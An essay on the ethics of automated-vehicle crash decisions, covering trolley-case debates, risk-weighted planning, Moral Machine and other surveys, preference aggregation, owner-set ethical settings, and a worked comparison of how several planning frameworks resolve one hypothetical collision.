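Under the Stanford and Ford principles, a car should brake in its lane, even if it hits a pedestrian, when the only alternative is to endanger someone else. People disagree about whether engineers should spend much effort on such cases. Philosophers call the simplest ones trolley cases, after Philippa Foot's example of a runaway tram whose driver can stay on course and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) gives three conditions for a trolley case: a collision is unavoidable, the car can choose who is harmed, and the outcome of each action is known. Crash dilemmas also include cases in which harm is not certain but every manoeuvre puts someone at serious risk.

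### What trolley cases leave out

*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) identifies three differences between trolley cases and real crashes. A bystander at a switch decides alone and on the spot, whereas many people decide in advance how to program a car. Trolley cases ignore moral and legal responsibility. They also assume known outcomes, whereas real crashes involve risk, and Nyholm and Smids consider reasoning about risk "categorically different" from reasoning about facts. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) nevertheless defends the comparison, arguing that even where it fails, working out the differences helps to show what matters in real crashes.

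Himmelreich points out that a car can only estimate how likely it is that a collision is unavoidable and what each manoeuvre would probably do. He adds that people disagree deeply about trolley cases, so a society has to reach a political compromise, and one person's answer to a dilemma cannot provide that.

He would rather study ordinary manoeuvres, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view or turning left across traffic. People know roughly what "slow down" means, but engineers must give a machine an exact speed, and every car with the same software will use it. Copying recorded human driving doesn't solve the problem, because studies have found that whether drivers yield to a pedestrian varies with the pedestrian's age and race. The law can also distort everyday driving. American courts award larger damages when a victim earned more, which gives manufacturers a financial reason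 to make their cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones, a problem that trolley cases would not reveal.

Himmelreich accepts that rare situations will occur in the long run and that a car needs some programmed response to them, and his argument does not depend on their rarity. But he told general readers that "Extreme situations are a distraction" from the harder questions about ordinary traffic.

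Veljko Dubljević of North Carolina State University likewise traces many accidents to low-stakes decisions, such as driving five miles an hour over the limit or rolling through a stop sign (NC State, 2025). His group developed a way to collect data on how people judge such decisions. In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) interviewed experts about ambiguous everyday traffic and found that several reasons often apply at once and that their importance depends on context. He then built a supervisory layer that scores trajectories against such reasons and that engineers can add without replacing the existing planner.

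### Putting a price on each risk

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, proposes that a car multiply the severity of each possible bad event by its probability and compare the totals. He takes an example from a Google patent, in which a car has stopped behind a truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give it a better view, but at these risks:

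| Bad event | Severity | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Car hits a pedestrian who runs out | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Camera loses its present view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses its present view | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
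| Move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The penalties total 8 if the car is going straight and 58 if it plans to turn right. The car should move only if seeing the light is worth more than the total penalty.

An investigator can trace this calculation after a crash, and it always yields an action. Goodall contrasts it with Gerdes and Thornton's ranked duties, under which a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding a collision instead of braking and accepting a mild one.

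However, the table itself contains moral judgements, such as treating 2,000 spoiled turns as equal to one pedestrian hit by the car. Goodall stresses that the patent's figures are only examples, but any real figures would also set such a ratio. He quotes US government values of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. A planner that used both would accept a 1 in 85 million chance of killing someone to save one passenger half a minute. Gibea and Uszkai (2026) argue more generally in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* that replacing moral theories with risk calculations leaves moral assumptions in place. When the European Union regulated bull bars on cars, for instance, it moved some risk from pedestrians to vehicle occupants because pedestrians are more vulnerable.

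Goodall would still use trolley cases to check a strategy for unwelcome results. If a car programmed only to maximise safety must hit one of two motorcyclists, it will always hit the one wearing a helmet. Many people would find that unfair, so the test exposes a fault in the strategy even if no car ever faces that situation.

### Can a good car avoid the choice?

Some engineers reject the problem. David Twohig, a former manager at Waymo, says a self-driving car should never face a trolley case, because its designers built it to avoid such cases and never to react too late. Volvo Autonomous Solutions takes a similar view, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026).

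Twohig is right that driving more slowly can prevent a dilemma. When the pedestrian steps out from behind the parked van, a car travelling at 40 km/h instead of 50 could stop within the 8 metres available. But if the pedestrian stepped out 3 metres ahead, the car would have to be passing the van at about 25 km/h to be sure of stopping. Someone has to decide how slowly the car should pass parked vans, and at any practical speed some pedestrians will step out too close for it to stop. Other road users can also cause collisions that no caution by the car would have prevented. The Mobileye engineers who developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety started from that premise.

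Himmelreich has a more careful version of the argument. He suspects that when a collision is unavoidable, the car seldom has enough control left to determine who is hit. A system failure that makes a crash unavoidable may also disable the steering. If the car is working and moving slowly, there may be time to steer, but then the harms are unequal, because a pedestrian might die where a passenger would only be hurt if the car hit a wall. At a speed that would kill the passenger too, there may be no time to steer. He presents this as a worry that engineers would have to confirm.

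*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) goes further and argues from vehicle dynamics that the best emergency stop is the right response in all such cases. Braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip. A car that uses 80% of its grip to steer has only 60% left for braking, since the two forces combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle.

How far this settles the matter depends on speed. If the tyres allow an acceleration of 8 m/s² in any direction, moving 2 metres sideways takes about 0.7 seconds.

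| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to move 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 10 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 20 m |

At 50 km/h, a car needs similar distances to stop and to steer around a person, and with only 8 metres it can do neither, which supports the sceptics. At 100 km/h, a car can steer around a person 35 metres ahead, but if it only brakes it will hit them at about 50 km/h. If somebody else is in the next lane, the car has to choose which person to put at risk. These figures overstate the advantage of steering, because a real car takes time to start turning and then has to straighten up without skidding. Even so, the difference between the two distances on fast roads looks too large for an emergency stop to always be the best response.

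### Tests of common sense

In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, Julian De Freitas and three co-authors argued that crash dilemmas are too contrived to be useful and should not inform engineering or policy. In a later paper, *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) proposed changing the dilemmas' premises substantially but still using invented situations to reveal how a car behaves.

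Examiners assume that a person who passes a short driving test has enough common sense for situations the test did not cover. De Freitas and colleagues do not make that assumption about automated vehicles, so they want regulators to test common sense as part of testing the rules of the road. The car should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable, criteria that Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas* lists under the acronym SPRUCE. "Uniform" means treating situations that seem alike in the same way, and "explainable" means that people can understand what caused the car's actions.

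For the parked van, such a test could start five seconds before the pedestrian appears. Examiners would check whether the car slowed down, did so smoothly enough for the driver behind, and behaved the same way at the next van. More than one response could pass. These behaviors are much closer to what engineers can change than the choice of whom to hit. But the criteria can conflict. A car that slows sharply at every van may be safer for pedestrians but less predictable for drivers behind, so somebody still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

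### Keeling's reply

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) grants for the sake of argument that no car will ever encounter a trolley case. He compares these cases to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law helps predict how real gases behave. He argues that an idealised case can likewise show which features of an act make it right or wrong, and that real acts share some of those features.

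Keeling gives the example of a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A car can either brake, in which case the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving the crowd. Most people would presumably allow the car to brake. But a car whose only duty was to minimise harm would have to ram him, so harm cannot be all that matters. Keeling concludes that designers have a reason to make cars sensitive to the difference between killing and letting die.

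He answers the point about uncertainty with the standard formula for decisions under risk. An action's expected utility is

p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + … + pₙUₙ

where each U is the moral value of a possible outcome and each p its probability. Trolley cases help to determine U, and nobody can calculate an expected value before deciding what has value. Real crashes add the probabilities, and Keeling thinks the question of which features belong in U stays the same.

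The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks a planner should only minimise harm, but it gives an engineer less help in choosing the numbers. If ramming the motorcyclist has a 40% chance of killing him, and braking gives each of five pedestrians a 20% chance of dying, the expected deaths are 0.4 for ramming and 1.0 for braking. If killing counts twice as much as letting die, ramming scores 0.8 and the car rams him, but if it counts three times as much, ramming scores 1.2 and the car brakes. The original case shows that killing counts for more, but not whether the factor is two or three. An absolute ban on killing fits the formula even worse, because a car that gave killing infinite weight could not accept any chance of it and would never drive.

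The comparison with physics is also imperfect because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, but there is no similar measurement for a moral intuition about an imaginary crash. Himmelreich doubts such intuitions for this reason, since people judge best in familiar surroundings.

Keeling concedes that algorithms such as Leben's, which take a trolley case as input and return a verdict, require knowledge that a car will not have and do not fit the way engineers build the software. He considers this objection decisive. In his view, philosophers should explain what makes an action right, and engineers and others should use that explanation during design, so that the car need not reason through it on the road.

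### The same choice spread over a fleet

Another reply to the sceptics does not rely on a trolley case. Goodall describes a second Google patent, in which a car on a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. It moves slightly towards the small car, because hitting that would do less damage. The shift hardly matters on any one trip, but over millions of miles he expects truck drivers to have slightly fewer crashes than the drivers of small cars, who never agreed to this trade-off.

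In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a company's fleet overtakes cyclists 100 million times a year on roads with oncoming traffic, and the company must choose one standard gap.

| Gap left for the cyclist | Cyclists seriously injured per year | People in cars seriously injured per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 1.2 m | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| 1.4 m | 20 | 35 | 55 |

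When a car passes a cyclist with a gap of 1 metre, the cyclist's chance of serious injury is 1 in 2 million. No car in the fleet ever decides to hit someone, but if the company widens the gap to 1.2 metres, it spares 25 cyclists a year and injures 10 more people in cars. Widening it again to 1.4 metres spares only 5 more cyclists and injures another 15 people in cars. An engineer who wants the fewest total injuries would choose 1.2 metres, while one who gives cyclists' injuries four times the weight of other people's would choose 1.4.

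Unlike in a trolley case, nobody knows beforehand who will be hurt by these choices, and afterwards nobody can tell which cyclist a wider gap would have saved. People who cycle and drive equally would probably prefer a gap of 1.2 metres to one of 1.0, because their total risk falls. But people who never cycle face a small extra risk for the benefit of others, so the company still has to decide how to share risk fairly.

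The argument refutes the claim that engineers can eliminate the choice between victims through design. It also supports the sceptics' view that the place to look for that choice is ordinary driving, and Goodall and Himmelreich both use it to direct attention there.

A company could also make the choice without noticing. If the fleet spent a year at each of the two smaller gaps, the difference in cyclists' injuries would vary by about 9 either way by chance, so a fall of 25 would stand out. The rise of 10 among people in cars would be harder to separate from chance. With a fleet a tenth of the size, about 5 cyclists would be injured at one setting and 2 or 3 at the other, too few to tell the settings apart. The company would have to rely on near misses and simulated crashes.

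### What investigators have found

In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The software failed to recognise a person in time, and the crash did not involve a trade-off between her safety and anyone else's.

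Recalls and investigations from 2025 and early 2026 concerned similar failures of perception, prediction and rule-following. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars because the cars could drive into chains and gates across the road. Its recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) listed 16 such collisions and no injuries. That October the agency opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing, and Waymo recalled its software again in December. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, issued a recall the same month because its cars could cross the centre line near junctions and stop in front of oncoming traffic. California later banned Waymo from driving on freeways after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones.

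In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, in almost exactly the situation of the pedestrian behind the van. According to NHTSA's summary, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo said its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. The agency opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. It was asking about the approach speed, as Himmelreich or De Freitas would, rather than where else the car might have steered.

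None of these official accounts describes software choosing between victims, but two other incidents come closer. Chang and colleagues cite a Waymo car in Austin that swerved around a fallen scooter rider, which would have been a crash dilemma if somebody had been alongside the car. In Romania, a Tesla did endanger others when it steered away from one person and hit an oncoming car, but the outcome does not show whether any software had compared the two risks.

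### How often do such choices arise?

The absence of clear trolley cases is weak evidence of how common they are. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case arose only once every 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 a year. Waymo's cars have driven a little over 200 million miles without a driver, so at that rate the chance that they have encountered one is about 1 in 60.

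Even if those 200 million miles certainly contained no crash dilemma, a standard statistical rule gives a 95% confidence limit of about 3 per 200 million miles, so the true rate could still be that high. At that rate, all the world's driving would produce 180,000 crash dilemmas a year. The robotaxi record is therefore consistent with crash dilemmas being either almost unknown or fairly common.

Crash reports cannot narrow this range much, even as automated vehicles drive more miles. NHTSA requires companies to report these vehicles' crashes, including the injuries and the speed and movement of those involved, but the reports have no entry for other manoeuvres the car could have made. If a car brakes and hits a pedestrian to avoid swerving into a cyclist, the report records an ordinary collision. There may be no report at all if the car swerves and narrowly misses both.

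To count crash dilemmas, regulators would need recordings from crashes and near misses, and the miles driven on each type of road. For each event, they would also need the trajectories the car could still have followed and the estimated risk each posed to every person nearby. If a single trained model drives the car and keeps no list of rejected trajectories, engineers could reconstruct the options in simulation. Regulators would also have to define a serious risk, because far more events would count as dilemmas at a threshold of 1% than at 10%.

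Engineers could use the same recordings for a test that matters more for design, replaying each event under several ethical settings, such as lowest total risk, extra weight for cyclists, and a ban on endangering anyone not already at risk. They could then count how often the settings produce different trajectories and estimate how many injuries would shift from one group to another. If the car brakes in its lane under every setting in nearly all the events, the choice of framework matters little in emergencies, even if crash dilemmas are common.

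## Who should set the values?

The main candidates for setting a car's ethical values are the public, whose views researchers collect in surveys; the car's owner, who could select a setting; the manufacturer; and the state. Engineers could replay recorded crashes under several ethical settings to see how much the choice of setting matters, but this would not establish who is entitled to make it.

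### What people approve of and what they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys with 1,928 American residents, who were not necessarily representative of the population. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how designers ought to program cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one.

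The answers changed when the researchers asked about buying such a car. Participants in the third survey imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each type of car. The median was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In the fourth, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. They gave the algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for how moral it was and 50 for how much they wanted it in other people's cars, but only 33 for how willing they were to buy it.

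Governments could require every car to minimise casualties, but participants disliked that too. Their average support for legal enforcement was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the regulation could therefore cause deaths by delaying a safer technology.

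A calculation with invented figures shows how easily this could happen. Suppose human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion kilometres, automated cars that protect their passengers cause 2, and automated cars that minimise casualties cause 1.9. If passenger-protecting cars do half of all driving, the overall rate is 6. If a regulation makes every automated car minimise casualties but reduces their share of driving to 49%, the rate rises to 6.03. Similarly, the psychologist Kurt Gray predicted in Science News that accidents would fall even if every driverless car protected its passengers, because such cars do not speed and have no driver who might be drunk or texting.

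The surveys are weak evidence of how people would behave now. Participants in 2015 were imagining a product they could not buy, and the researchers did not assume that the attitudes would last. Many people now use the technology as robotaxi passengers, who pay for a ride and do not choose the algorithm. The survey questions also involved situations in which someone was certain to die. In a German survey that Krügel and Uhl published in 2024, participants chose manoeuvres in ordinary traffic that carried only risks, and they were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. The conflict between conscience and self-interest may be milder when the sacrifice is a slightly higher risk.

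### Forty million answers

The Moral Machine website, where visitors choose which of two groups a car kills, collected far more answers. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions, from 233 countries and territories, in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test six traits, with two dilemmas for each: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of victims. The software also randomly varies whether the car has to swerve, whether one group is inside it, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

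This random variation lets the researchers estimate how much each factor matters on its own. For each trait, they compare how likely people are to spare a group that has it with how likely they are to spare a group with the opposite trait. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for the young than for the old. Since one group always survives, the young group survived in roughly (1 + 0.49) / 2, or about 75%, of the dilemmas that set young against old. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Respondents had weaker preferences for women, fit people and people of high status.

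The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into a Western cluster of North America and much of Europe, an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern cluster of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

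Visitors chose to take part, so even a sample this large does not represent any country's population. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the data as decisive. For example, they do not ask Germany to drop its ban on distinguishing victims by age, but they think officials must be ready to explain the ban and to face a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

### When the question changes

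Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that users of the Moral Machine website seemed to favor some groups over others because it did not let them choose equal treatment. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to one of two versions of the question. The first version made participants choose which group the car should save, and 87.7% chose women over men. The second added the option of treating both groups equally, and 97.9% chose it.

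People might have preferred this option only because it did not mention killing, so in a second study, with 843 Americans, the researchers described a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering a given trait. Most respondents still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But 53.1% wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Respondents were therefore split on whether rule-breakers should get less protection, which Kauppinen and the Stanford and Ford engineers also disagree about.

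The two sets of results are compatible, because people can lean one way in a forced choice without wanting a car to act on that leaning, and the third option lets them say so. Bigman and Gray imagine the website making visitors choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. The Moral Machine let visitors state how important each of the nine factors was to them, but the 2018 article did not analyse those answers.

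Judgements also change when outcomes are uncertain. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* summarises survey research in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, even when another manoeuvre would have done more good. More of them accepted a swerve when they did not know the probabilities than when they did. This default is close to what the Stanford and Ford principles require, and it is hard to detect with a website where every option means certain death for somebody.

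The same person may also answer differently on another day. In a 2024 study, Conitzer's group asked participants the same questions about kidney patients in each of ten sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to the controversial questions about 10% to 18% of the time. At that rate, someone who repeated a Moral Machine session would decide one or two of its 13 dilemmas differently. Averaging over millions of people removes most of these random changes, but not the effect of a slanted question.

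How the question is asked also matters for the 2026 study of scaling laws, which scores language models by how closely they match the average Moral Machine respondent. A model that ignored gender would score as less human on that factor, although nearly all of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted a car to ignore it. A close match may therefore mean only that the model has reproduced people's answers to a forced choice. Even perfect predictions of the public's considered views would not amount to people's consent to a risk.

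### From a preference to a rule

A designer who copies survey answers into a planner assumes that the answers show what people want cars to do, and that cars should do what most people want. Bigman and Gray's results cast doubt on the first assumption. The second needs a separate argument, because many people can share a preference that is wrong. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, Goodall said that the public's answers include "some unethical actions such as prioritizing dogs over criminals".

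Differences between countries are another reason for caution. Respondents in countries with more unequal incomes favoured people of high status more strongly, and Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may have shaped these moral preferences. A manufacturer that adjusted its cars to local opinion would give poor pedestrians the least protection in the countries where they are already worst off.

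Whether regional settings could be right depends partly on what makes any action right. *The Relativistic Car* considers a case where most people in one culture believe an action is right and most people in another believe it is wrong. A relativist concludes that the action is right for members of the first culture and wrong for members of the second. A universalist holds that it is either right for both or wrong for both, so one culture must be mistaken. But universalists can accept some regional differences for practical reasons. For example, a car that is slow to yield is more dangerous in places where pedestrians cross anywhere and expect cars to give way.

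Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views cannot replace moral reasoning and only relocates it, because someone still has to decide who takes part, how to measure their preferences and which procedure combines them. They divide a machine's moral decision into three stages: evaluating the morally relevant features of each option, classifying options as permissible or not, and selecting one. For instance, a survey could set how much weight a car gives to endangering people who were previously safe, but only after a designer had decided that this feature counts and that the car may trade it off against others.

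*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* used the answers of 51,122 Moral Machine visitors who had completed all 13 dilemmas to count how often each person followed or disregarded the principles of several moral theories. It left out gender, fitness and social status because the theories do not distinguish between people on those grounds. Leaving them out is defensible, but it was a moral choice that the researchers made before they counted any answers.

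### Majorities and minorities

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied how Noothigattu and colleagues averaged 1.3 million sets of weights. They used a simplified model with two groups, in which everyone within a group has the same preferences. Each group's weights form an arrow of length 1. If the angle between the two arrows is θ, the groups agree on a fraction 1 − θ/180° of randomly drawn pairs of options.

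Suppose 70% of people care only about reducing total injuries, with weights (1, 0), and 30% care only about not endangering bystanders, with weights (0, 1). These weight vectors are 90° apart, so the groups disagree about half of all pairs of options. The average is (0.7, 0.3), which lies about 23° from the majority's vector. The minority therefore gets its way in 23/90, or about 26%, of the disputed cases, although it makes up 30% of the population. Its share shrinks as the groups' disagreement grows, and would fall to about 13% if their vectors were 150° apart.

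The result is worse for the minority if people misreport their views. The majority in the example could report weights of (0.90, −0.43), as if it were in favour of endangering bystanders. The average would then be

0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0)

which points exactly where the majority wants, so the majority wins every disputed case. Neither group could do better by changing its report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins everything whenever such a stable outcome exists. If the groups are nearly opposed and nearly equal in size, there is no stable outcome, and at least one of them always has a reason to change its report.

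Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, because no car was going to follow their answers. People would have a reason to exaggerate only if a government announced that a survey would be binding and they knew roughly how others were answering. The finding about honest answers does not assume any of this, but it sets a demanding standard, since the majority gets its way completely in an ordinary referendum and few people call that tyranny.

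Outvoting a minority is more serious when the minority also bears the danger. If one respondent in ten rides a bicycle and the other nine would rather not wait behind bicycles, an honest vote could produce a narrow passing gap that mostly hurts the outvoted cyclists. The cyclists need a limit on what the vote may decide, such as a maximum risk that the car may impose on anyone, because correcting how the responses are averaged would not protect them.

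Other ways of combining views also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to exaggerate, but with two uniform groups the majority always wins, even when everyone is honest. Under a "randomised dictatorship", the designer picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority prevails 30% of the time, but the method leaves much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't picked. If a different person could be picked for each car, two identical cars could also treat the same cyclist differently. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula alone can reconcile conflicting values, and want people to debate those values as well.

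### Public judgement as evidence

Few researchers who collect these answers propose programming them directly into vehicles. Awad and colleagues argue only that designers should know what the public thinks, since people who reject a car's ethics may refuse to buy it or share the road with it. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares virtual reality with written surveys, says that such studies do not provide a blueprint. They can show where intuition differs from theory or regulation and supply starting values for a formal model.

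On this view, a survey result is one piece of evidence among several. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* takes its name from reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Under this method, the preference for cars that spare the young would be a reason to re-examine the principle of equal treatment. If the principle held up, and people dropped the preference when given the option of treating everyone equally, officials would have good grounds to set the preference aside. Some scholars cited in *Goodness behind a wheel* similarly recommend combining lay intuitions with expert judgement.

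Surveys can contribute to legitimacy as well as provide evidence, since people have a stronger claim to be consulted about a risk they have to live with. Good evidence comes from people who understand braking distances and have thought about the case, even if there are only a few dozen of them. For legitimacy, everyone affected must be able to take part, including people who will never ride in the car. A website that attracts volunteers interested in technology meets neither requirement well.

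### A setting for the owner

Another answer is to let each owner decide. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) describes an "ethical knob" that Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed in 2017. Its altruistic position favours people outside the car, its egoistic position favours the passengers, and its impartial position gives both equal importance. Each position would come with a different insurance arrangement. The knob is attractive because human drivers already make such choices and answer for them.

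It would also accommodate differences in values. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* found that British respondents generally favoured saving the most lives, while Japanese respondents much more strongly preferred to prioritise pedestrians. The researchers suggest possible reasons, including a sense of social responsibility, news coverage of accidents involving elderly drivers, and lower car ownership.

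Gogoll and Müller argued in the same year for one mandatory setting, because they thought free choice would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. For illustration, suppose two owners, A and B, share the road. Each owner's own car exposes them to a risk of 3 deaths per million people a year if it is impartial and 1 if it is egoistic. The other owner's car adds 2 if impartial and 6 if egoistic. The table gives A's total risk first, then B's.

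| | B chooses impartial | B chooses egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses impartial | 5, 5 | 9, 3 |
| A chooses egoistic | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

Choosing the egoistic setting lowers A's own risk by 2 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose it and each faces a risk of 7, when each would have faced 5 if both had chosen the impartial setting. A law requiring the impartial setting would make both of them safer, so even selfish owners have a reason to support it.

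The argument depends on the egoistic setting adding more harm to others than it spares its owner, here 4 against 2. That is plausible if the impartial setting minimises total harm, and the trade-off in the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues also suggests it.

The argument also depends on owners being the people in danger. If all the extra harm fell on pedestrians who never own a car, the other owner's car would add 2 to each owner's risk under either setting. Two egoistic owners would then face a risk of 3 each instead of 5, and both would vote against the mandatory setting. Owners have a self-interested reason to support regulation only as far as they expect other people's cars to endanger them, so the state needs an argument from fairness to protect everyone else.

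Insurance could correct part of the problem without a ban. An insurer could charge egoistic owners $37.60 a year for the 4 extra deaths per million, based on the US government's figure of $9.4 million for preventing a death. At that rate, the reduction in the owner's own risk is worth only $18.80, so an owner who valued safety as the government does would refuse to pay. But many people would pay the charge to feel safer, and their payments would not reduce any cyclist's risk of death.

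Reed and colleagues oppose the knob for two other reasons. An owner who chose the egoistic position might have to live with the death of a pedestrian who would have survived under another position. And the manufacturer would still have to define what the car does in each position, so its engineers would still make most of the moral decisions. An egoistic position would also be hard to reconcile with the EU rule against prioritising occupants. Robotaxis are owned by companies, so a knob in one would either give the decision to the operator or let each passenger set the risk for everyone on the route.

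### Manufacturers and governments

If nobody else sets the values, the manufacturer does. It knows its system best and can correct a mistake with a software update, but it also has to please its customers, who rarely include the cyclists its cars overtake. Reed and colleagues expect that if manufacturers decide, cars of different brands will behave differently in difficult situations, and not always as society would wish. They report that the developers they spoke to would prefer clear guidance to making these decisions themselves.

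One proposal is that governments write "ethical goal functions", mathematical statements of what counts as good and bad driving, which every car would have to follow. An international body, perhaps the United Nations forum on road traffic safety, would define the common format, and each country would set its own values after consulting the public. A minister would be accountable for the result. Cars would load each country's values on crossing its border, and owners could not alter them. Manufacturers could still compete on comfort or a sporty feel within those limits.

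The function would apply all the time, because nobody can define in advance which situations are exceptional enough to switch it on. Reed and colleagues want it to take account of who acts, what they do and how observers see those actions, as well as what happens to the people affected. They leave the formula to future research.

Public consultation would not produce easy agreement. Reed and colleagues examined responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which had asked when an automated car may exceed the speed limit or drive onto the pavement. Its 178 respondents included manufacturers, police forces, law firms and private individuals. Some would never allow speeding, while others would allow it briefly, for instance to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived. Most accepted driving onto the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision, but only about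 a third accepted it to keep traffic moving.

People agree more easily on general statements. At a European conference in 2021, everyone who answered an online poll agreed that the software should put safety above comfort and travel time. But that agreement doesn't settle how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, which a goal function has to specify.

Reed and colleagues add that regulators need not understand utility functions to govern this way. That is optimistic, because an official who approved the Munich planner's principles would not see from the formula that equal weights can cause levelling down. The official could, however, see it in simulation results. Reed and colleagues want governments to test goal functions in simulation, and to let the public experience them there, before making them law. If the results listed injuries separately for cyclists, pedestrians and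 people in cars, legislators could judge the distribution of harm without reading the mathematics.

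## One driving conflict decided by each framework

A regulator can compare the frameworks most easily by applying each to the same case. The hypothetical case below uses illustrative risk figures that are far higher than those of ordinary driving, which keeps the arithmetic short.

A car with one occupant is travelling on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. A cyclist cuts in illegally, too close for the car to be sure of stopping. Another car, with only its driver inside, is approaching in the opposite lane, and a wall runs along the roadside. The planner has three trajectories to choose from:

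| Trajectory | Person at risk | Chance of collision | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Cyclist | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| Brake in lane | Occupant | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Swerve over the line | Occupant | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Swerve over the line | Oncoming driver | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Steer into the wall | Occupant | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 |

Only two people are at risk. Whether the car brakes or swerves, they are in the same collision, so either both are harmed or neither is.

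### Totals, worst cases and whose risk counts

The simplest planners reduce this table to one number per trajectory and pick the lowest.

| What the planner minimises | Brake | Swerve | Wall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.156 | 0.080 | 0.090 | Swerve |
| Greatest harm to any person | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Wall |
| Greatest risk to any person | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.090 | Swerve |
| Risk to the occupant | 0.006 | 0.040 | 0.090 | Brake |
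| Risk to everyone else | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0 | Wall |

The second and third rows use different versions of maximin and lead to different choices. The version in the second row ignores probability, so it rates a likely bump against the wall as better than an unlikely head-on crash. The case gives no survival figures for Leben's algorithm, in the third row, but if we use risk in place of the chance of dying, the algorithm would swerve.

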